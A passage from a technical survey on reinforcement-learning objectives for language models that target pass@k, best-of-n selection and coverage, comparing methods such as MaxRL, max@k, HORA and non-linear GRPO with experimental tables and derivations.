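These advantages need reliable labels. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) used them without known answers, treating the model's majority answer as correct, and pass@k declined during training. Pass@k training relies on rare successes on hard problems, where the majority answer is most often wrong. The answers also became more alike, with the standard deviation of their lengths falling to 400–650 tokens, compared with 800–1,500 when training used the true labels.

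### Reusing a batch for several updates

All these methods assume that the current policy generated the answers. To save computation, many systems make several updates from one batch, so after the first update, the answers come from a slightly older policy. For a single answer, the standard correction multiplies its reward by $\rho = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$, the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For max@k, the correction multiplies each group's reward by the product of its $k$ ratios.

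Bagirov and colleagues, in *The Best of N Worlds*, simplify this product by writing each ratio as $1+\delta$ and keeping only the first-order terms, which gives $1+\sum\delta$. With $k=4$ and every ratio at 1.05, the exact product is 1.216 and the approximation is 1.20. With every ratio at 1.2, the exact product is 2.07 and the approximation is 1.8.

A short recursion can compute the exact sum efficiently, although they justify the approximation by describing that sum as exponentially hard to compute. The recursion works because, once the rewards are sorted, the sums over groups are elementary symmetric polynomials. With the eight samples they used, there are at most 70 groups for any $k$.

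They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 2,490 CodeContests problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They chose this graded reward because ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward had lowered pass@1 from 21.1% to 9.2%, while the graded reward raised it to 25.7%. The table shows max@128, the average share of tests passed by the best of 128 programs.

| Training | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | LiveBench | CodeForces | MBPP |
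|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 59.8% | 24.1% | 22.6% | 61.9% |
| PKPO | 64.7% | 53.0% | 22.7% | 20.0% | 48.4% |
| Max@k, centered and divided by standard deviation | 69.3% | 57.9% | 28.0% | 22.9% | 67.3% |
| Max@k with off-policy correction | 71.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 25.5% | 71.0% |

PKPO did worse than the untrained model on all five benchmarks. The centered version of the same objective beat PKPO on all five, by 3 to 19 points. This is evidence for centering, although the two versions also differ in whether they divide by the standard deviation.

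The off-policy method had the best result on four benchmarks, and Bagirov and colleagues found those four leads statistically significant. With three updates per batch and one pass through the data, ordinary training reached 70.1% on CodeContests and 60.8% on LiveCodeBench, 1.7 and 0.8 points below the off-policy method. After four passes, ordinary training reached 62.7% on LiveCodeBench, above the off-policy method's 61.6% after one pass. Longer ordinary training can therefore bring similar gains on some benchmarks.

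### Training for every k at once

The methods so far require a choice of $k$. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this choice by maximizing the logarithm of the success probability. This is what cross-entropy does in supervised learning, but here many different responses can count as correct. Expanding the logarithm in powers of the failure probability gives

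$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla\log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1. MaxRL keeps all terms up to the number of samples $m$, and needs only a small change to the usual code. It divides the sum of $\nabla\log\pi$ over right answers by the number of right answers $c$ instead of by $m$. If no answer is right, it makes no update.

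To see why this works, recall that $\nabla p = p\,S_+$, where $S_+$ is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's right answers. Whenever a batch contains a right answer, the MaxRL update has an average value of $S_+$. This happens with probability $1-(1-p)^m$, so the overall average is

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)^m\bigr)S_+ = \frac{1-(1-p)^m}{p}\,\nabla p = \sum_{k=1}^m (1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

This is the sum of the first $m$ pass@k gradients, each divided by its $k$. More samples make the estimate more precise, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to the logarithm.

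To reduce variance, Tajwar and colleagues subtract $1/m$ from every answer's weight, so a right answer gets $1/c-1/m$ and a wrong one gets $-1/m$. They still skip batches with no right answer, which lowers the highest $k$ from $m$ to $m-1$. With four samples, the advantages are 3/4 and −1/4 when one answer is right, three times the ordinary values in the earlier table. When three are right, they are 1/12 and −1/4, the same as the ordinary ones.

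### How much weight does each problem get?

For right-or-wrong rewards, each method's average update on a problem is a weight times $\nabla p$. The table gives these weights for several success rates. The GRPO and MaxRL columns assume 16 samples per problem, and the MaxRL column includes the subtraction. Only ratios within a column matter, because multiplying a column by a constant is like changing the learning rate.

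| Success rate | Ordinary | GRPO | Pass@2 | Pass@8 | MaxRL | Logarithm, $1/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3.7 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.0000008 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 3.7 | 0.02 | practically 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Pass@8 gives a problem with a 1% success rate about 120 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate, while MaxRL gives it seven times the weight of the 50% problem. Unlike pass@8, MaxRL keeps training on problems that the model usually solves, which may help preserve pass@1.

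GRPO's weights rise again for easy problems, so a problem with a 99% success rate gets as much weight as one with a 1% success rate. Tajwar and colleagues give GRPO's weight for very large batches as $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 10 at a 1% success rate. With 16 samples, the weight at that success rate is only 3.7, because only 15% of batches contain a right answer and none of these methods learns from the others.

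Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem, and tested them on four benchmarks. MaxRL's pass@k was higher than both the untrained model's and GRPO's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and its pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. With an exact verifier, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to solve the same share of problems.

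Smaller experiments show the effect of the objective more clearly. In one, a network with 3 million parameters learned to solve mazes from 1 million different examples, so repeated training data cannot explain the results. MaxRL with four samples per maze did better than ordinary reinforcement learning with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. Another experiment used an image classifier, for which the logarithm's gradient could be calculated exactly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched training with the exact gradient, while ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress from its low starting accuracy.

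MaxRL handles only right-or-wrong rewards. Tajwar and colleagues also made every update with fresh samples, and they leave reusing batches to future work.

### Use in released models

It is unclear whether any company has trained a released model with these objectives. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta, ByteDance and JetBrains developed several of the methods, but their papers describe experiments on existing open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and do not report using the methods to train a released product. The developers' technical reports would be the place to look for such use.

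## Does ordinary training lose coverage, and what does training for coverage cost?

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@k in several of the experiments described so far. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this usually happens when the reward is an exact check of the answer. In their view, such training helps a model find answers it could already reach, but adds no new ones and loses some.

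### Base models overtake trained ones at large k

Yue and colleagues mostly compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, trained with GRPO on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They drew up to 1,024 responses per problem on six benchmarks and gave both versions of each model the same prompt.

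With one sample, the trained models scored higher than the base models. As the number of samples $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. The pattern was the same for programming problems and for mathematics problems with images.

Lucky guesses could favor the base models, since their answers vary more, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The pattern also held for code, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests.

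They also listed which AIME 2024 problems each 7B model solved at least once. The base model solved 23 of the 30, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Some of this difference may be chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has only a 64% chance of solving it within 1,024 tries.

The clearest evidence comes from a run that varied only the length of training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

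| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on the test problems by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Yue and colleagues also compared GRPO at 150 steps with five other algorithms. Pass@256 on the test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six were slightly above the base model. These results suggest that the loss comes mainly from training for too long, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

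Less varied output explains part of the loss of coverage. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point.

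Other groups have found similar results. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that accuracy rose but coverage did not for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen2.5 models on four benchmarks. At the largest $k$ (256 or 1,024), the GRPO-trained model had lower coverage than the untrained model in eight of the 12 comparisons, higher coverage in three and the same in one. Many of these gaps amount to very few problems, since one problem is worth 3.3 points on a 30-problem AIME test.

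### A model whose coverage rose

In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found no loss of coverage in one GRPO run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table gives pass@k over 1,506 problems from five mathematics benchmarks.

| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.2% | 38.6% | 47.4% | 55.4% | 62.7% |
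| After GRPO | 42.6% | 56.1% | 61.4% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| GRPO's lead in points | 23.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 6.7 |

The range of $k$ alone may explain why this result differs from the others. From $k=8$ onwards, GRPO's lead over the base model shrinks by 3.6 points each time $k$ doubles. If that continued, the base model would overtake GRPO at around $k=120$, within the range that Yue and colleagues reported.

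The choice of model may matter too. Wang and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2025 with $k=1024$. The base model scored 56.7%. GRPO reached 63.3% after training on one set of problems and 56.7% after training on another, so it never scored below the base model. A 3B Llama model fell from 53.3% to 50.0% on the same test. These differences are only one or two problems, so they are weak evidence.

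The number of updates can't explain the difference, because Zhang and Zhang made 8,000 and Yue and colleagues made at most 450 in the run above. Repetition might explain it. Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per update from a pool of 2,000, so each problem came up about 29 times. Zhang and Zhang used 32 per update from a pool of 73,290, so each came up about 3.5 times on average. Repeated passes over the same data also reduced coverage in the supervised experiments described earlier. *Beyond Pass@1* supports this explanation, since it finds that adding to and updating the training problems helps keep a model's answers varied.

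The tests also differed in maximum response length. Zhang and Zhang cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, while Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384. If the base model often reached the limit, some of GRPO's gain may come from learning to finish within it.

### Gains and losses in the same run

A small change in coverage can hide larger changes in which problems a model solves. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 tries. Training made some of them solvable, but as it continued, the model failed on more and more of the other problems that it had been able to solve. Training only on problems with no correct answer among eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems with higher success rates could lower it. These results contradict the strongest claim by Yue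 and colleagues, that training adds nothing new, but support their finding that it removes solutions.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that coverage losses will concentrate on problems that the base model solves only rarely. In its simplified model, which has one wrong approach and one rare correct approach, training can settle on the wrong one before it samples the correct one. If the correct approach appears in 1% of samples, a group of eight samples misses it 92% of the time.

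*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that coverage narrows early in training and can expand later, as the model begins to explore. In the run by Yue and colleagues, however, most of the loss came late, possibly because they repeated a small set of problems many times. Neither pattern has been shown to hold generally.

The dispute matters less for a system that draws 8 or 32 samples, because GRPO's coverage was well above the base model's at those values of $k$ in the Qwen3 run. For such a system, it is more useful to compare ordinary training with training that aims at coverage.

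### How training for pass@k can lower pass@1

With right-or-wrong answers, training for pass@k multiplies each prompt's ordinary gradient by the weight $w_k = k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the success rate on that prompt. The weight is never negative, so on any single prompt, a step that raises pass@k also raises pass@1. Average pass@1 can still fall, because all prompts share the same model parameters and an update that helps one prompt can hurt another (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026, *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*).

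Let $J_k$ be average pass@k over all prompts. For each prompt $x$, define its agreement with the ordinary objective as $a(x) = \nabla p(x)\cdot\nabla J_1$. This is negative if improving that prompt tends to lower average pass@1. Averaging over prompts gives

$$\nabla J_k\cdot\nabla J_1 = \mathbb{E}_x[\,w_k(x)\,a(x)\,].$$

A small step along the pass@k gradient lowers pass@1 when this quantity is negative. It can't be negative when all prompts have equal weight, because the average of $a(x)$ is the squared length of $\nabla J_1$. So the two gradients conflict only when some prompts have negative agreement and success rates low enough that pass@k gives them most of the weight.

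Barakat and colleagues illustrate this with a model that chooses between two answers, the first right for an easy prompt and the second right for a hard one. The model represents the prompts by nearly identical features, $(1,-0.1)$ and $(1,0.1)$, so raising the probability of the second answer on one prompt also raises it on the other. For pass@10, the hard prompt's weight is 3.9 and the easy prompt's is 0.0000002. The table shows the effect of one large training step, recalculated from their setup.

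| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 85.8% | 10.0% | 47.9% | 82.5% |
| After the step | 71.8% | 21.1% | 46.5% | 95.3% |

The easy prompt loses 14 points and the hard one gains 11. The loss barely affects pass@10, because ten tries that each have a 72% chance of success almost never all fail. The conflict doesn't require a large $k$. In this example, the gradients conflict when the hard prompt's weight is more than 1.55 times the easy prompt's, and with pass@2 it is already 6.3 times as large.

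Barakat and colleagues looked for the same conflict in language models by measuring gradients on MATH problems for two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They kept only easy and hard problems, which for the 8B model meant 464 with success rates above 85% and 86 with rates below 10%. Hard problems tended to have negative agreement, and in both models the pass@k weights changed the average agreement from positive to negative. The experiment was a stress test that left out problems of medium difficulty and measured gradients only in the last hidden layer, so it doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

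Their training experiment is more informative. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs and tested it on a held-out set of 500 MATH problems. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
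| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40 (both 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.5 points). The tradeoff worsened during training. Pass@8 rose by 1.2 points and pass@1 fell by 0.9 in the first 250 steps, compared with a rise of 0.4 and a fall of 1.5 in the last 250. The negative cosines fit the proposed explanation, but a matching run trained for pass@1 would show how much of the fall in pass@1 comes from the objective and how much from noisy updates.

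Training for coverage can leave pass@1 lower than ordinary training would, even without interference. In the earlier example with two independent prompts, training for pass@4 raised pass@1, but by 3.7 points less than ordinary training did. Tang and colleagues, and Ousherovitch and Tewari, also reported pass@1 losses relative to ordinary training, so interference may or may not have caused them. Interference explains the more serious case, where pass@1 falls below its starting value. Neither loss is inevitable, as Chow and colleagues' models gained about 4 points on single samples.

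### The case against pass@k as an objective

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a lack of exploration but should not be the training objective. On one prompt with right-or-wrong answers, its gradient has the same direction as the pass@1 gradient, so training on pass@k adds no incentive to try a different approach. The gradient also vanishes when success is very rare, because there are almost no correct answers to reinforce, and when success is nearly certain, because the weight $w_k$ is then close to zero. Yu recommends using other methods to encourage exploration.

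For a single prompt, the pass@k gradient does point in the same direction as the pass@1 gradient. But training covers many prompts, and Barakat and colleagues reply that pass@k reweights them, which can turn the overall gradient away from that of pass@1 and even make the two conflict. With graded rewards, the argument fails even for a single prompt, because max@k changes which responses training favors.

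When training for coverage, the signal is meant to vanish at high success rates. It also vanishes at low success rates, which is a problem, but ordinary training has the same problem, and its gradient there is about $k$ times smaller. Under either objective, the model can't learn from correct answers it never samples. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of eight samples contains a correct answer only 0.8% of the time, however the samples are weighted.

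### Combining objectives

One way to address these problems is to train for pass@k first and pass@1 afterwards, as in the experiments by Walder and Karkhanis and by Chen, Qin and colleagues described earlier. The second stage is meant to turn gains in coverage into single-sample accuracy, which Chen, Qin and colleagues consider more important in practice.

Another option is to optimize a weighted average of the two, with weight $\lambda$ on pass@k and the rest on pass@1. In the two-prompt example, a small step improves both measures only if pass@10 has between about 8% and 12% of the total weight. Below that range pass@10 falls, and above it pass@1 falls. The range depends on the current success rates, so a developer would have to adjust $\lambda$ during training. Barakat and colleagues suggest limiting the largest weights, or reducing the weight of prompts whose gradients conflict with pass@1,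 but have not tested either in full training.

Zhang and Zhang's own method, GGPO, improved both measures without an explicit mix. It gives the correct answers in a group the most total weight when only one answer is correct, and it favors correct answers whose probability has grown least. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it reached 46.6% at $k=1$ and 73.9% at $k=32$, 4.1 and 4.5 points above GRPO. Without the preference for answers whose probability has grown least, GGPO's update is close to MaxRL's, and its average single-sample accuracy was 45.1%, compared with GRPO's 42.6%. GGPO also periodically updates its reference policy, and without those updates it did much worse than GRPO, so the weighting alone doesn't account for its results.

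### Spending more samples on hard problems

Larger groups directly address the shortage of correct answers. When Zhang and Zhang increased GGPO's group size from four to 16, pass@1 rose by 0.4 points and pass@32 by 1.9, but each update required four times as many retained responses. Yue and colleagues increased GRPO's group size from eight to 32 and found a slight improvement in pass@k, but the base model still overtook the trained model.

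Another approach keeps the total number of samples fixed and moves them to the problems where they are most useful. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (2025) does this with DARS, which adds samples for problems with low success rates. Wang and colleagues' method, HORA, first draws eight samples for every problem. It then gives each extra sample to the problem where it estimates the highest chance that the sample will be the first correct one among that problem's extra samples.

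To estimate these chances, HORA first treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the eight results. If all eight answers were wrong, the chance that the first correct answer comes on the first extra sample is 10%. It is 8.2% for the second extra sample and still 1.0% for the 21st. If all eight were right, the chances for the first three extra samples are 90%, 8.2% and 1.4%. HORA can therefore give many extra samples to a problem with eight wrong answers, but only one or two to a problem with eight right ones.

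In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, HORA allocated 58% of the extra samples to the 15% of problems with no correct answer so far. Each of these problems got 104 extra samples on average, of which 3.6 were correct. A problem with a 1% success rate has a 68% chance of at least one correct answer in 112 samples, compared with 27% in an ordinary group of 32.

The table compares GRPO and HORA with the same total number of training samples.

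| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.9% | 94.2% | 2.6% | 70.0% |
| GRPO | 70.8% | 93.4% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| GRPO with HORA | 73.9% | 94.4% | 9.2% | 73.3% |

HORA had higher coverage than GRPO in 10 of the 12 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and benchmark, and its pass@1 was similar or better. The gain in pass@1024 on AIME 2025 is only two problems, so the consistency of the gains is better evidence than the size of any one. HORA changed the time per training step by between −2% and +7%.

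Sending every extra sample to the problems with no correct answer worked less well. With Qwen2.5-3B, this rule lowered pass@1 on all four benchmarks and cut pass@1024 on AIME 2025 from 70.0% to 56.7%. DARS reached 50.0% on the same test, though its schedule may not have used the full number of samples. HORA's advantage disappeared with 16 samples per problem instead of 32, because the first eight left too few to reallocate between problems.

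### When does the trade pay?

Suppose training for coverage raises pass@k by $G$ points and lowers pass@1 by $L$ points. If a share $s$ of requests gets $k$ samples and an exact check, while the rest get a single sample, average accuracy improves when

$$s > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

In the pass@8 experiment by Barakat and colleagues, $L=2.40$ and $G=1.65$ after 500 steps, so the gain offsets the loss only if at least 59% of requests get eight samples. Stopping after 250 steps lowers the threshold to 42%. Tang and colleagues found larger gains on programming problems, where their pass@8 policy gradient method raised pass@100 by 12 points over ordinary training. Even with a pass@1 loss of 6 points, the top of their reported range, the gain would offset the loss once a third of requests got 100 samples.

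The same formula gives a rough requirement for the verifier. Suppose every request gets $k$ samples, and the verifier picks a correct candidate, if there is one, on a share $s$ of problems but chooses at random on the rest. Accuracy is then pass@k on the first group and pass@1 on the second, so the 500-step model needs a verifier that works on at least 59% of problems. This assumes that the verifier's failures are unrelated to difficulty. If it fails more often on hard problems, where training for coverage helps, the requirement is higher.

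To calculate these thresholds, a developer needs pass@1 and pass@k for each candidate model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends estimating both from the same large set of samples. Comparing whole pass@k curves can also show how much sampling a method saves. In Zhang and Zhang's results, GGPO solved 66.2% of problems with eight samples, slightly more than GRPO's 65.7% with 16. A developer with an exact verifier could therefore use GGPO instead of GRPO and halve the number of samples without losing accuracy. Users who draw only one sample would benefit too.

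## Can one policy be trained to serve several rewards through selection?

The discussion so far has assumed that all users share one reward. But some people want brief answers and others want detailed ones, and a policy trained on their average preference may satisfy neither group. A system that samples several responses can pick a different one for each user. Takakura and colleagues train a single policy for this purpose and call the approach *inference-aware meta-alignment*. After training, selection adapts the output to each user without changing the model's weights.

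Let $R_i[\pi]$ be the expected value of reward $r_i$ when the system also selects with $r_i$. The training objective is

$$\max_\pi \; g(R_1[\pi], R_2[\pi], \dots) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The function $g$ combines the users' results. It can be a weighted average, the minimum, or a smooth compromise between them.

### Two users who want opposite things

Suppose each response is a number $y$ between 0 and 1. One user's reward is $1-y^2$, which is highest at 0, and the other's is $1-(1-y)^2$, which is highest at 1. The average of the two rewards is highest at $y=0.5$. Without a KL penalty, ordinary training on this average therefore produces a policy that always outputs 0.5, and each user gets a reward of 0.75. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they are all the same.

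If the system draws $n$ responses, the first user gets the smallest and the second gets the largest. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a response is at most $y$. Maximizing the users' average reward means minimizing

$$\int_0^1 \bigl[\,y\,(1-F(y))^n + (1-y)\,F(y)^n\,\bigr]\,dy.$$

We can minimize the bracket separately at each $y$. Setting its derivative with respect to $F$ to zero gives

$$\left(\frac{F}{1-F}\right)^{n-1} = \frac{y}{1-y}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(y) = \left[1+\left(\frac{1-y}{y}\right)^{1/(n-1)}\right]^{-1}.$$

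This $F$ rises from 0 to 1, so it is a valid distribution function. For $n=2$, $F(y)=y$, so the best policy is uniform and each user's expected reward is $5/6$, or about 0.83. For larger $n$, the best policy puts more probability near the ends of the interval.

| Samples | Responses below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Expected reward after selection | Expected reward from one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.750 | 0.750 |
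| 2 | 20% | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.954 | 0.577 |
| 8 | 84% | 0.997 | 0.535 |

Putting half the responses at exactly 0 and half at exactly 1 would be too extreme for two samples. Both samples would land at the wrong end for a given user a quarter of the time, so that user's expected reward would again be 0.75.

With a single reward and an exact scorer, ordinary training and training for selection conflict only when there is a KL penalty. Here they conflict even without one, because no response is best for both users.

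### When some preferences are rarer

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, study the same kind of objective for users who each accept only one answer. If group $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of users, the best policy gives that group's answer the probability

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{(s-1)\,w_i^{-1/(n-1)}}{\sum_j w_j^{-1/(n-1)}},$$

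where the sum covers the $s$ largest groups, and $s$ is as large as possible while every probability stays positive.

Suppose three groups make up 50%, 40% and 10% of users, and $g$ is the average. With two samples, the policy gives their answers probabilities of 56%, 44% and 0%, so the smallest group never gets its answer. With four samples, the probabilities are 47%, 43% and 10%. If $g$ is the minimum instead, each answer gets a probability of one third, and with two samples every group, including the smallest, finds its answer 56% of the time.

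With two groups, the formula reduces to the one given earlier for a model that can't tell which of two answers is right. The same mathematics applies whether users disagree or the model is uncertain about a single correct answer. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) makes the related point that the best policy stops varying its choices once the reward is known.

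### Non-linear GRPO

The expected reward of a single response is linear in the policy's probabilities, but selection makes it non-linear. Takakura and colleagues' algorithm, *non-linear GRPO*, therefore replaces the objective at each step with a linear approximation around the current policy. The slope of this approximation, called the functional derivative, serves as the reward for an ordinary GRPO update. The algorithm then draws new samples and recalculates the derivative.

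For best-of-n, the derivative is the integral given earlier for expected reward. It depends on the share of the current policy's responses that score at or below each reward level, which the algorithm estimates from a group of $m$ responses to the same prompt. With the scores sorted as $r_{(1)}\le\dots\le r_{(m)}$, the $i$-th response gets the reward

$$-\sum_{j=i}^{m-1} n\left(\frac{j}{m}\right)^{n-1}\bigl(r_{(j+1)}-r_{(j)}\bigr).$$

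With several users, the algorithm calculates this once for each reward function and takes the weighted sum. Suppose the policy in the two-user example produces responses at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows each response's combined reward minus the group average.

| Response | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO on the average reward | −0.075 | +0.075 | +0.075 | −0.075 |
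| Non-linear GRPO, best-of-two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-linear GRPO, best-of-four | +0.056 | −0.056 | −0.056 | +0.056 |

Ordinary training pulls the responses towards the middle. Training for best-of-two leaves them evenly spread, because that is already ideal for two samples. Training for best-of-four pushes them outwards.

The calculation takes little more than sorting the scores, and $n$ can exceed the group size. PKPO and similar methods give unbiased estimates but need at least $n$ samples per prompt. The estimates here are biased, though in a synthetic test by Takakura and colleagues, the bias nearly vanished once the group size reached $n$.

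Non-linear GRPO also removes three restrictions of InfAlign-CTRL, which handles only win rates, a single reward, and best-of-n-type procedures, although InfAlign's coupled equations are general. InfAlign-CTRL relies on placing all responses on one quantile line, where the reference policy is uniform. With several rewards, a response has a separate quantile for each, and the correlations between these quantiles depend on the model and the prompt, so a developer can't work out one transformation in advance. Non-linear GRPO doesn't need one because it estimates the reward from new samples at every step.

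### What the convergence proof covers

The proof makes two assumptions about the combined reward after selection. It must be concave in the policy, so the linear approximation is never too low. It must also be smooth, so the approximation is too high by at most $L$ times the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. If every step is solved exactly, then after $T$ steps the objective falls short of its maximum by at most

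$$\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)}{(1+\beta/L)^T-1},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi^*$ the optimum.

Both assumptions hold for any procedure that weights responses by a smoothly increasing function of their quantile. Such procedures include best-of-n and a variant that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. Averaging the users' results or taking their minimum preserves concavity. For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, $L=n(n-1)$. With $n=4$ and $\beta=0.1$, the shortfall after 500 exact steps is at most 0.0016 times the KL divergence in the formula. Doubling $n$ to 8 raises $L$ from 12 to 56, so the guaranteed progress is much slower.

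In practice, the algorithm estimates the derivative from samples and solves each step only approximately. A second theorem allows for this by adding $2(\varepsilon+\delta)/\beta$ to a similar bound, where $\varepsilon$ measures the squared sampling error and $\delta$ the squared optimization error. For best-of-n, Takakura and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{n^2(n-1)^2\,r_{\max}^2}{m}.$$

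The error bound shrinks as one over the group size and doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, but it is very loose. With $n=4$, $\beta=0.1$ and the experiments' group size of eight, the added term is 360, although the reward never exceeds 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 28,800 responses per prompt, so the evidence that eight are enough comes from experiments.

The proof doesn't cover worst-of-n, because its objective is not concave, or majority voting, because it doesn't use reward quantiles. It also doesn't cover soft best-of-n, although Takakura and colleagues derive a training reward for that method.

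### Training for soft best-of-n

*Soft best-of-n* draws $n$ responses and returns each with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$. A low temperature $\tau$ makes it behave like best-of-n, and a high one makes the choice nearly random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that as $n$ grows, the returned response follows a distribution proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$. Takakura and colleagues train for this limit. The derivative is

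$$\frac{e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z}\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar R\bigr),$$

where $Z$ is the policy's average of $e^{r/\tau}$ and $\bar R$ is the expected reward after selection. Training encourages only responses that score above $\bar R$. The largest penalty falls on responses that score exactly $\tau$ below it, because selection already makes much worse ones very unlikely.

The limit can be misleading when the system draws few samples. Suppose a policy scores 1 on 1% of its responses and 0 on the rest, and $\tau=0.1$. The formula gives an expected reward of 0.996, because a score of 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of a score of 0. But at least one of four samples scores 1 only 3.9% of the time, so the true expected reward with four samples is about 0.039. Training for a small $n$ would need the exact distribution, which *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) obtains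 by averaging the selection probabilities over all possible sets of $n$ responses.

The same policy shows why the limiting objective isn't concave. A second policy that always scores 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.6, so the average expected reward for the two policies is 0.798. If a coin flip picks the policy before each sample, the formula gives 0.740. Mixing policies can therefore lower the objective below the average for the separate policies, and training may stop at a local maximum.

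### Experiments on length and on helpfulness against harmlessness

In their first experiment, Takakura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model, with two rewards for response length. One peaks at 50 tokens and the other at 150, and each falls with the square of the distance from its peak. Apart from scale, this is the two-user example, with 50 tokens corresponding to 0 and 150 to 1. Ordinary GRPO produced responses of around 100 tokens. Meta-alignment produced both short and long ones, with a stronger split for larger $n$ or lower $\tau$, as the theory predicts. Meta-alignment also worked for $n=16$ with only eight responses per prompt.

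This experiment shows that the algorithm can find the intended kind of policy. But length is an easy case, because a program can measure it exactly and a user can ask for a short answer.

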